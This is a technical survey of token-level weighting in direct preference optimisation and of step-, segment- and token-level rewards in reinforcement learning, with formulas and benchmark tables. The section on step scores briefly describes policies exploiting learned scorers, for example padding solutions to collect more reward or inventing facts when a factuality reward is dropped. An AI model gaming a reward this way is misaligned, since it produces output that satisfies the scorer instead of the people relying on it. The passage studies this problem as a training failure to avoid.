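Many tokens in a preference pair have little to do with why one response won. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 vocabulary entries made up 55% of all response tokens in the HH dialogues and 86% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair shared. DPO multiplies every token's log-ratio by the same β, so a comma gets the same weight as the word that made the answer wrong.

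Token-weighting methods keep the label for the whole response, and most also keep DPO's logistic loss, but they give each token its own weight. If $h^w_t$ and $h^l_t$ are the log-ratios of the tokens at position $t$ in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\omega^w_t$ and $\omega^l_t$ are their weights, the general loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t \omega^w_t h^w_t - \beta \sum_t \omega^l_t h^l_t\Big)\Big]$$

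When every token weight is 1, the sums are the log-ratios of the two responses and the loss is DPO's. A weight of 0 removes a token's log-ratio from the margin, but the model still conditions on that token when predicting later ones. Changing the token weights also changes the whole pair's weight in the gradient. For example, if masked tokens contribute 0.2 to a margin of 0.5, removing them raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.38 to 0.43.

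Equal weights are harmless where two responses begin with the same words, because the log-ratios of those words cancel. In "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 15", this applies to everything before the last digit. Once the responses diverge, even identical tokens, such as commas, follow different text, so their log-ratios no longer cancel. Unequal weights can also prevent cancellation in the shared opening. If a token there has weight 1 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one, half its log-ratio remains in the margin. Training then makes the token more likely, although it appears in both responses and so can't explain the judge's choice.

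### Weights from a previously trained model

TGDPO, from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, trains a model with DPO first and uses that model's token scores to weight a second run. If $\hat r_t$ is β times the log-ratio between the DPO-trained model and the reference model, the weights are

$$\omega^w_t = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t, \qquad \omega^l_t = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t$$

Suppose the first run made a token 7.4 times as likely, which is a log-ratio of 2. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the token's weight is 1.1 in a chosen response and 0.9 in a rejected one. If the first run instead made the token 7.4 times less likely, the two weights swap.

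Multiplying out the margin shows what the weights add:

$$\beta(h_w - h_l) + \alpha\beta\Big(\sum_t \hat r^w_t h^w_t + \sum_t \hat r^l_t h^l_t\Big)$$

The first term is DPO's margin. The second has a plus sign for both responses, so it favours the tokens that the first run made more likely, even those in the rejected response. TGDPO therefore combines preference training with a pull toward the earlier DPO model.

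The formula gives the token in the example a weight of only 1.01 when β = 0.01, the better of the two values tested for the first run. This is puzzling because changing α from 0.5 to 2 greatly sped up training in the experiments. The implementation may scale the scores differently.

TGDPO's derivation, like TDPO's, leaves normalising constants that don't cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop these constants because they don't depend on the policy and the logistic function is increasing. Dropping them preserves the direction of improvement for a single pair, but it changes the target when judges disagree. If 62% of judges prefer one response, the margin plus the constants should reach about 0.5, the log-odds of 62%, but TGDPO trains the margin alone towards that value.

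Two related methods also compare the probabilities of different models. SePO trains a model with DPO on part of the data, compares its token probabilities with the reference model's, and then trains the policy only on selected tokens, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. TIS-DPO compares a version of the model steered towards good responses with one steered towards bad ones. It creates the two versions with either prompts or extra training.

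### Weights from the policy's own probabilities

ConfPO selects tokens in which the policy has little confidence, so it needs no second model. This choice is plausible because the gradient on a token's own score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. A token at 99% therefore produces a fiftieth of the gradient of one at 50%, and dropping confident tokens removes little direct training signal, although it still changes the margin. But low confidence can also mean that a token has many equally good alternatives.

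*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested ConfPO on the narrow problem of training models to talk with autistic children without affirming their wrong answers, a form of sycophancy. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, ConfPO avoided sycophancy in 68–73% of cases across three models, compared with 79–87% for DPO. Only about 60% of the low-confidence and sycophantic tokens overlapped, which Lai and colleagues consider a reason for ConfPO's limited gains.

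PORT, short for Preference Optimization via Robust Token-Level Reweighting, also uses the policy's probabilities, but its purpose is to reduce the damage from wrong labels. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive weights that should shrink when a label is likely to be wrong and when the tokens at that position produce a large gradient. Neither quantity is cheap to obtain during training, so the algorithm uses a substitute:

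1. It pools the policy's probabilities for all response tokens in a batch and converts each to a rank between 0 and 1.
2. At each position, it subtracts the chosen token's rank $F^w_t$ from the rejected token's rank $F^l_t$.
3. It gives both tokens the weight $\omega_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho(F^l_t - F^w_t)}$, with γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3 in the experiments.

The weight is 1.85 if the chosen token has rank 0.9 and the rejected one has rank 0.2, and 1.22 if the ranks are reversed. A high-ranked rejected token may mean that the label is flipped, but it may also mean that the policy is wrong and still needs to learn from the example. PORT reduces the weight in both cases, much as KTO gives little weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong.

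The substitute is also rough. Its correlation with the quantity it replaces was 0.45, so it accounts for about a fifth of that quantity's variance. At these settings every weight must lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT doesn't suppress any token relative to DPO with the same β. A constant weight of 1.5 would be the same as multiplying DPO's β by 1.5, so part of PORT's effect could come from a change in β. A run with ρ = 0 would show whether it does.

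### Weights from attention

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes its output at a given position. AttentionPO, from Huang and colleagues, uses attention to find the tokens that affect a comparison. It gives the reference model both responses without showing which was preferred, and prompts it to name the better one with a single token, "A" or "B". It then takes the last layer's attention from the position of that answer to every response token, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads.

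A second pass swaps the order of the responses, and the algorithm averages the two sets of values. It then scales them to sum to 1 within each response. Language models attend heavily to the first token of a text whatever it contains, and here that token received 8–13% of the total, so the algorithm resets its value to the average. Finally, it multiplies each value by the response's length, so that the average weight is 1, as in DPO.

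The resulting weights are very uneven. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the largest weight in a chosen response was typically around 30 times the average. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the error in their derivation, but that limit is informative only when the weights are close to equal, so it gives little assurance here.

The tokens with the highest average weights included "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", as well as the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't". A judgement could plausibly depend on these tokens. But the published averages use the values that sum to 1 within each response, which raises the averages of tokens that appear in short responses. The average value is 0.2 in a five-token answer and 0.0025 in a 400-token answer. Words such as "Neutral" and "Positive" may rank highly partly because they often form most of a short answer.

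Huang and colleagues also asked the model to state in words how important each part of a response was. It couldn't reliably reproduce the responses, and only about 10,000 of some 60,000 training pairs were usable. After five training passes over those pairs, the policy won 61% of comparisons on ArenaHard, against 52% with attention weights, but did slightly worse on the other two benchmarks.

### Weights from word counts and edits

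Anisotropic DPO (ADPO), proposed by Saini and colleagues, needs only a list of common tokens. It counts the tokens in both responses of the first 4,000 training pairs, then gives weight 0 to any vocabulary entry that accounts for more than 0.2% of the total and weight 1 to all others. The list has about 50 entries, mostly words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, formatting marks and whitespace.

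To check whether such tokens carry a preference signal, Saini and colleagues gave edited HH responses to an existing reward model:

| What the reward model received | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| The complete responses | 67.8% |
| Only the frequent tokens | 51.7% |
| Everything except the frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| The responses with equally many random tokens removed | 56.7% |

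The frequent tokens alone are nearly useless for predicting the choice, and removing them hurts prediction less than removing random tokens. However, a response without its function words is an odd input for a reward model, so comparing the edited versions with each other is more informative than looking at the absolute numbers.

A frequent token can still be decisive. In an audit of the method on UltraFeedback, the list for Qwen 2.5's tokenizer also contained the digits 0 to 5 and the marker that ends a response. With that list, the pair "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 15" would have a margin of exactly zero, so the model would learn nothing directly from the pair. The final digits have weight 0, and the unmasked word "answer" cancels because it follows the same text in both responses.

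TD-DPO sets token weights by comparing the two responses. To build the pairs, Lai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite a model's answer with as few changes as possible, turning a sycophantic answer into an acceptable one or the reverse. The algorithm finds the longest stretch of text that the two answers share, then repeats the search on the remaining pieces. In the rejected response, tokens in shared stretches get a weight below 1 and edited tokens get a weight above 1. All tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1. Because the answers differ so little, the edits are likely to be the reason a judge prefers one of them, although they need not be.

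### How much do the weights help?

Each team reports a gain over DPO, but the comparisons differ in the care they took with the baselines. The table gives win rates in per cent, except for TD-DPO, where the figure is the share of answers without sycophancy according to GPT-4.1:

| Method | Model and test | DPO | SimPO | Weighted method | Baseline settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 43.9 | Described as optimal for DPO |
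| AttentionPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 49.0 | 56.8 | 60.8 | From an earlier search, for both DPO and SimPO |
| ADPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 50.4 | 48.5 | 53.1 | Three values of β for DPO, a separate search for SimPO |
| PORT | Llama 2 7B, AlpacaFarm with 30% of labels flipped | 56.8 | not included | 67.6 | Same training conditions; a search for PORT's γ and ρ |
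| TD-DPO | Llama3-Chinese 8B Chat, sycophancy test | 78.6 | 83.0 | 88.5 | Same fine-tuned model and training pairs |

The first three rows use the same base model, yet SimPO scores about 2 points below DPO in two of them and nearly 8 points above it in the third. Differences in data, judges and settings therefore change the results by more than TGDPO or ADPO improves on DPO.

TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard across four combinations of model and labelling method. AttentionPO's results were mixed. With the Instruct model, it scored 52.1% on Arena-Hard, below DPO's 54.0%. With a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, it beat DPO by 11 points on Arena-Hard but trailed SimPO by more than 10 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

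Its lead over other token-level methods is less certain, because Huang and colleagues used settings found by search for most baselines but not for TDPO, TI-DPO and OTPO. TI-DPO combines gradient size with a fixed curve over token positions, and OTPO uses distances between the model's internal vectors for tokens. On the fine-tuned model, TI-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate only from 9.2% to 9.9%, and TDPO reached 12.0% compared with DPO's 22.9%. TDPO came close to DPO on similar tests run by Saini and colleagues and by the TGDPO team, so poor settings probably explain much of the gap here.

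The ADPO paper compares more of these methods. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, TGDPO reached 52.0%, SparsePO 51.4% and SePO 50.7%, all above DPO and below ADPO's 53.1%. Saini and colleagues tried three values of β for these methods, although each method also has its own settings.

PORT's advantage over DPO grows with the number of wrong labels. On HH, its win rate exceeded DPO's by 9 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 13 with 40%. SamS, which filters training pairs, was the best of the pair-level methods for noisy data and came much closer to PORT. On AlpacaFarm, it reached 64.8% with Llama 2 and was level with PORT with Qwen3 4B. None of the baselines is another token-level method, so the results don't show whether PORT's weights are better than other token weights.

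### Do early tokens deserve more weight?

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes a "reward-generation gap", a mismatch between what a direct loss optimises and how the model generates text. Early tokens influence everything that follows, but DPO's sum over tokens gives them no extra weight. The model also learns to predict later tokens after the opening of a stored response, which helps it during generation only if it produces a similar opening itself. The paper proposes cutting both responses to the length of the shorter one, which increases the early tokens' share of the loss.

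D2PO applies the idea by giving the token at position t a weight of $\gamma^t$, with γ below 1. With γ = 0.98, for example, the hundredth token has a weight of about 0.13 and the two-hundredth about 0.02. These weights also limit the influence of length, since they add up to 43 in a 100-token response and 50 in a 500-token response, whereas DPO's add up to 100 and 500. They could therefore improve results by removing the reward for extra text, even if early tokens had no special importance.

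Huang and colleagues object that weights based on position ignore what a token means. A mathematical solution can start well and go wrong in its last line, where D2PO would give the error little weight. They also found in their data that the first tokens were usually stock phrases of little importance, which is why AttentionPO resets the first token's weight. The two positions are compatible if importance has two meanings, since an opening phrase may tell a judge almost nothing about quality and still determine what kind of answer the model writes.

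### Has the reward model come back?

A method that trains a model to score tokens seems to bring back the reward model that DPO removed. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to TIS-DPO in the PORT paper, where they say it depends on external reward models whose errors can carry over into the policy. Huang and colleagues also object to the burden of training extra models.

For TGDPO and SePO, the objection is largely right. Each depends on a separately trained scorer, even if that scorer is a language model trained with DPO's loss. But the scorer has a smaller role than the reward model in classical RLHF. It affects how much each stored token counts and never rates new text from the policy, so the policy can't search for responses that exploit the scorer's mistakes. The human or AI label still determines which response is preferred.

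AttentionPO avoids the extra training but still uses a model as a judge. ConfPO and PORT use probabilities that training computes anyway, and ADPO uses counts. Reward models still helped create the data in many of these experiments. For TGDPO, ADPO and AttentionPO's Instruct runs, the starting model wrote five responses per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as the pair.

### Credit assignment or regularisation?

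A method can improve results without finding the right tokens, because weights can also act as regularisation by limiting how closely the policy fits the labels or how far it moves, regardless of which tokens they favour. A direct test would shuffle the weights among the tokens of each response and train again. If the gain remained, credit assignment couldn't be its cause.

Saini and colleagues come closest to this test, and they describe ADPO as selective regularisation. Masking 50 random vocabulary entries gave a win rate of 50.2%, about the same as DPO's 50.4% and below ADPO's 53.1%. But 50 random entries cover hardly any text, whereas the 50 most frequent cover more than a third of it. Random selections needed about 21,000 entries to cover as much, and Saini and colleagues only counted tokens for these larger selections and didn't train models with them. The control therefore doesn't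 establish whether ADPO's higher win rate comes from masking frequent tokens in particular or from ignoring a third of every response.

ADPO's sensitivity to its threshold raises another doubt. Masking about 25 entries gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both below DPO. If the most frequent tokens were noise, masking half of the list should give part of the benefit.

TGDPO's results also allow both readings. A DPO model trained with β = 0.1 won 34.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.7% for one trained with β = 0.01. When TGDPO took its token weights from these models, it won 42.8% and 43.9% respectively. Perhaps the weaker model ranks tokens just as well, or perhaps the exact weights hardly matter. The source mattered much more in another experiment, which started from a fine-tuned model. There, TGDPO reached 12.8% with token scores from DPO and 26.9% with scores from SimPO,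 the stronger of the two models. Better credit assignment could explain this difference, but so could the pull towards the earlier model in TGDPO's margin.

Training until the loss stopped falling reduced DPO's win rate from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the token scores help separate good tokens from bad ones. The extra term can also enlarge the margin while changing the policy less, and the larger margin weakens the pair's training signal sooner. In that case the weights would work partly like early stopping.

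The case for credit assignment is strongest where researchers know in advance which words matter. Lai and colleagues trained models with DPO and TD-DPO on the same edited pairs, and a human expert found TD-DPO's answers free of sycophancy 5 to 9 points more often, depending on the model. DPO also shifted the probabilities of shared tokens more than TD-DPO did. But TD-DPO lowers the weight of shared text only in the rejected response, so part of each shared opening still counts positively in the margin. The loss therefore also trains the model to imitate that text, which could by itself preserve its writing quality.

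## How are rewards for single tokens or steps learned and used?

Token weights in a direct loss apply to stored responses. In reinforcement learning the policy writes new ones, so rewarding their parts takes a scorer that can judge text nobody has labelled. The following solution shows why that might be worth the trouble. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, keeps 6 pens and shares the rest equally among 5 schools. The chances in the table are invented:

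| Step | Chance of a correct final answer afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.6 | |
| "12 boxes of 8 pens make 96 pens." | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| "Keeping 6 leaves 80." | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| "80 divided by 5 is 16, so each school gets 16." | 0 | −0.1 |

The right answer is 18, and only the second step contains a mistake. An outcome reward checks only the final answer, so it is 0. If some of the policy's other solutions are correct, this one scores below the group's average, and training makes both the correct first step and the faulty second step less likely. Other samples eventually correct this, because the first step also appears in solutions that succeed, but longer responses need more samples. If ten steps each add an independent random amount with the same spread to the final score, nine-tenths of the variation in that score is noise when judging any one step. PPO's value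 model can remove some of this noise, to the extent that its estimates are accurate.

### Where denser rewards come from

| Source | What people or programs label | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | Faulty spans in a response | Sub-sentences, sentences or the whole response |
| Process reward model with step labels | Each step | Steps |
| Process reward model with estimated success rates | Final answers of sampled continuations | Steps |
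| Segment reward model | Pairs of whole responses | Short stretches of text |
| Implicit reward | Pairs or outcomes of whole responses | Tokens, which can be added up into steps |

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had workers mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, unsupported claims and missing information. The workers seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant or a sentence was false. The team therefore trained one reward model for sub-sentences, one for sentences and one for the completeness of the whole answer. The first two give a segment +1 if it is free of the error they detect and −1 otherwise, and PPO receives each reward at the end of the segment.

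On 200 test questions, human judges found the resulting answers more complete than those of preference-based RLHF in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They rated the overall quality higher in 30.5% of cases and lower in 24.5%, a difference of 61 wins to 49 that could easily be chance. Specific judgments were also easier to learn than overall preference. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, while a reward model for overall preference was right 57.2% of the time on its own task.

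In mathematics, the natural unit to score is the step, and a model that scores steps is called a process reward model (PRM). The best-known early study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), released PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. In a controlled comparison, it also trained small reward models on identical solutions with either step labels or outcome labels, using a larger PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better reward models at every amount of data. The comparison tested how well the reward models judge solutions, but it did not test how well a policy learns from their scores.

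*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels steps automatically. In the usual method, a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many of these continuations reach the known answer. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, define a step's score in terms of the probability that continuing from it leads to the correct answer. Most PRMs learn to classify each step separately as correct or incorrect. Li and Li instead train theirs to rank the steps of a solution, so that scores rise along correct steps, fall along wrong ones and leave a wide gap between the two groups. When the PRM chose among solutions from Llama 3 70B Instruct, this training raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 39.8% to 51.4%.

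Ordinary preference pairs can also train a reward model to score parts of a response. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, argue that single tokens are too small to judge, since many are fragments of words. Their method starts a new segment wherever the fine-tuned model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, on the assumption that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning. The reward model scores every segment and is trained to give a higher average score to the response the judges preferred. During PPO, the method spreads each segment's reward evenly over its tokens.

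The last source is the log-ratio between two language models, which DPO already turns into token scores. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applies this idea to reasoning. Training an outcome reward model of this log-ratio form on whole-response labels also yields step scores. On MATH, these scores outperformed a Math-Shepherd-style baseline with less than 1/38 of the baseline's training data, and adding step labels brought no further gain. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps training such a model during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest responses and their outcome labels.

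### Reinforced Token Optimization

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), from Zhong and colleagues, uses DPO to learn the rewards and PPO to optimise them:

1. Train a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ with DPO on preference pairs, then freeze it.
2. Have the policy write new responses, and read off the DPO model's log-ratio at every token.
3. Update the policy with PPO, using these scores as token rewards.

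The reward at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} \beta_3\, r_\phi(x,y) & t = T \\ 0 & t < T \end{cases}$$

The second term is PPO's usual KL penalty. The third comes from a small conventional reward model, which scores the finished response and keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short. The main experiments used $\beta_1 = 0.05$, $\beta_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta_3 = 1$. A token with a DPO log-ratio of 2 gets a reward of 0.10. If training has so far made that token twice as likely, the KL penalty subtracts 0.007.

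Without the third term in RTO's reward, the best policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta_1/\beta_2}$. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were equal, this would be the DPO model, but here the exponent is 5, so a response that DPO made twice as likely would get 32 times its original weight before normalisation. The policy would therefore exaggerate DPO's mistakes as well as its improvements, which is a good reason to keep a second reward model.

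RTO belongs to both families because it learns token rewards with a direct method and then uses them as a reward model in reinforcement learning. It still needs both the scoring model and the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid. The case for RTO is that classical RLHF works better when rewards arrive before the end of the response.

Zhong and colleagues support this with two theoretical results. The first concerns how many responses a learner must try to find the best one. If there are $A$ possible tokens at each of $H$ positions, a learner that sees only total scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses. In their example, a token's reward is the logarithm of its probability under an ideal model. Such rewards are never positive, so a learner that sees them can abandon an opening whose total is already too low. If the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under the ideal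 model, the paper's bound for this learner is at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ attempts.

That limit is too low for long responses. Suppose a response has ten positions with two possible tokens at each, and the best token always has probability 0.95. The best response then has probability 0.60, so $\xi = 1$ and the stated limit is 4. But an attempt may reveal only its first wrong token, so the search can take about ten attempts. Counting the openings of every length gives a limit of $H A^{\xi+1}$, or 40, which is still far below the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible responses. Token rewards therefore keep their advantage in this example, although a real policy generalises between responses and would never search them one by one.

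The second result concerns learning from stored pairs. It assumes that a token's reward is a linear function of known features $\phi(s,a)$, and it uses a cautious algorithm that lowers the estimated reward wherever the data are thin. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most

$$2\varrho\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^*}\big[\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

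Here $d^*$ describes the text that the best policy $\pi^*$ writes, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, and $\varrho$ scales the uncertainty. The norm is large for features that the preference pairs barely distinguish. If the pairs cover the best policy's text, the first term typically halves when the amount of data quadruples. The guarantee doesn't apply to the practical version of RTO, which doesn't adjust for uncertainty in this way.

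The main experiment started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and used UltraFeedback. PPO had an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO's conventional one had only 1 billion. Both columns give win rates in per cent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

| Method | Learned reward during reinforcement learning | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 13.2 | 9.2 |
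| DPO | none | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| TDPO | none | 20.1 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | none | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO | One score at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | DPO scores at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | DPO scores at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | DPO scores at the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | As RTO, with the DPO total subtracted at the last token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

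RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, and it beat SimPO by 1.5 and 5.8 points, respectively. RTO also matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 result with about an eighth of the data, and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off.

The last four rows help explain why it works. RTO, Semi-RTO and DDPO distribute the same token scores differently, and win rates fall as the rewards arrive later. In RS-PPO, the DPO scores cancel out over the whole response, so the learned total is just the small reward model's score. By the argument about potential functions, this changes how the policy learns but not which policy is best. RS-PPO still did about as well as RTO, so DPO mainly contributed a useful schedule of partial credit. That schedule would hardly matter with a perfect value model, but PPO's value model evidently wasn't good enough to work out the credit from a score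 at the end.

A test by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained GPT-2 Large to avoid toxic text, either with one reward at the end or with a reward after each sentence based on how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so again only the timing differed. Average toxicity, measured on the worst of four samples, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end and to 0.081 with sentence rewards.

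The evidence that RTO beats PPO is weaker than the evidence for the effect of timing. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 preferred RTO to PPO in 67% of 100 comparisons and to DPO in 61%. But PPO was a weak baseline there, since it lost 41% to 59% to the fine-tuned model it started from. DPO's scores also don't suit every task. Chen and colleagues' own token rewards worked better on GSM8K.

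### What can go wrong with step scores

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that human step labels are expensive and hard to scale. Short answers are an exception. Wu and colleagues' workers needed about six minutes per question to mark the errors in one answer, and about the same time to compare four answers. The reference answers averaged only 65 words, however, and the team first had to decide which errors mattered for this task and how finely to mark them. Yin and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what would make a single step correct in a summary or a conversation.

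Automatic success rates avoid the labour, but they depend on the model that finishes the solution. A strong model may recover from a faulty step such as 96 − 6 = 80, which gives that step a high score. If a weak model finishes the solution, a correct but unusual step may get a low score because the model fails to continue from it. The scores also go out of date as the policy improves, and they are noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points.

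A policy can exploit any learned scorer, and scoring each step gives it more opportunities to do so. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains the problem through a method called PURE. The standard approach sums future rewards, which also accumulates the scorer's errors and draws the policy towards steps that are scored too highly. For example, if a PRM gives 0.9 to any harmless step, a padded ten-step solution earns 9.0 and a concise three-step solution earns 2.7. PURE transforms the step scores before using them and combines them with verified outcomes.

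Wu and colleagues found that one reward can limit the effects of another. When they removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, much of it copied from the source passages. Without the factuality reward, answers became short and direct but contained many invented facts.

Exact matching against a reference solution has a different weakness, because it can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one reached by another route. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) rewards a small model for the share of its steps that agree with the worked solution in GSM8K, and mixes this with a reward for the final answer. When the step reward has 90% of the weight, a solution with three of four steps right and a wrong answer receives 0.675. A solution that reaches the correct answer by another route might match none of the steps and receive only 0.1.

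### Do finer rewards beat a single reward?

For open-ended chat, the most direct comparison comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained reward models at several levels and ran PPO with each. The first number in each cell is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the second the win rate on Arena-Hard:

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini Instruct | Phi3.1-mini, fine-tuned | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
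|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 / 32.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |

Segment-level rewards scored highest in every test. Yin and colleagues conclude that finer rewards don't always help, but this conclusion is based on the first model, where token-level rewards scored four points lower than response-level rewards on Arena-Hard. On the other two models, token-level rewards scored higher than response-level rewards on both benchmarks.

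The same segment reward model helped far less when PPO received only its average score at the end of the response (27.2 and 30.9 on Phi3-mini), which fits the evidence on timing from RTO. In the reverse experiment, a reward model trained on whole responses was used to score segments, and the AlpacaEval 2 result fell from 18.9 before PPO to 14.4. A reward model that is accurate on complete responses may be inaccurate on partial ones.

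Normalisation mattered as much as the choice of unit. Segment rewards typically differ between the start and the end of a response, so the method subtracts the average expected at each position and divides by the expected spread. With simpler normalisation or none, segment rewards scored 17.3 to 20.3 on AlpacaEval 2, well behind the response-level reward. A comparison could therefore rank the levels of reward differently depending on how well each was implemented.

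Mathematics and code are a harder test for step rewards because a program can often supply a reliable outcome reward. *VeriGate* (2026) treats step scores as useful and aims to add them to this reward without making it less reliable. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PRMs can give high scores to fluent but incorrect solutions. It therefore centres the step scores according to outcome before adding them, so that an incorrect solution is compared mainly with other incorrect ones.

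Step scores are most useful when all sampled solutions succeed or all fail. The outcome rewards are then identical, so every advantage based on them is zero and only the step scores distinguish the solutions. But in these groups, there is also no reliable signal to counteract errors in the PRM's scores.

Two other approaches try to avoid learned step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the PRM with programmatic checks on each step, which requires steps in a form that a program can check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to predict whether a solution is correct and rewards only that verdict. Reaching a sound verdict often requires examining the steps, so the model also gets better at finding errors in its written reasoning about the solution.

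Token scores from outcome labels are attractive for the same reason, but *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes them as noisy and prone to generalise poorly, much as Razin and colleagues found for implicit rewards in general. The evidence for denser rewards is therefore stronger in chat, where the alternative is also a learned score, than in tasks with a reliable checker.

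### Limiting updates per token or per response

Reinforcement learning involves another choice between tokens and responses, about the size of an update rather than the reward. The policy generates a large batch of responses and is then trained on it in several updates, which uses hardware efficiently. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The algorithm tracks the change with the importance ratio, which is the ratio of new to old probability that PPO clips.

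Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) computes a ratio for every token. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed at Alibaba, computes one for the response:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

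Because of the exponent, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Both algorithms compute a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then assign that advantage to every token in the response. Both also use clipping, so a response or token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above an upper limit, as does one with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below a lower limit.

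In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the upper limit was 1.27 for GRPO and 1.0004 for GSPO. Two changes to a good response of 1,000 tokens show what each limit catches:

| Change since the old policy | Response's probability multiplied by | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token's ratio is 1.4, the others are 1 | 1.4 | Clips that token | Clips nothing ($s \approx 1.0003$) |
| Every token's ratio is 1.001 | 2.7 | Clips nothing | Clips the whole response ($s = 1.001$) |

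GRPO limits large changes in the probability of any single token, but many small changes can add up unchecked. GSPO limits the average change per token, so the change it permits in the probability of a whole response still grows with length, to a factor of about 1.5 for 1,000 tokens and 55 for 10,000. Neither limit is strict, because updates from other responses can push a probability ratio past it.

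Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO misuses importance ratios. These ratios are meant to correct for sampling from the wrong distribution, but they work well only when averaged over many samples, and GRPO has only one sampled token at each position. The resulting noise builds up over long responses. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the correction should apply to the whole response, because the reward does.

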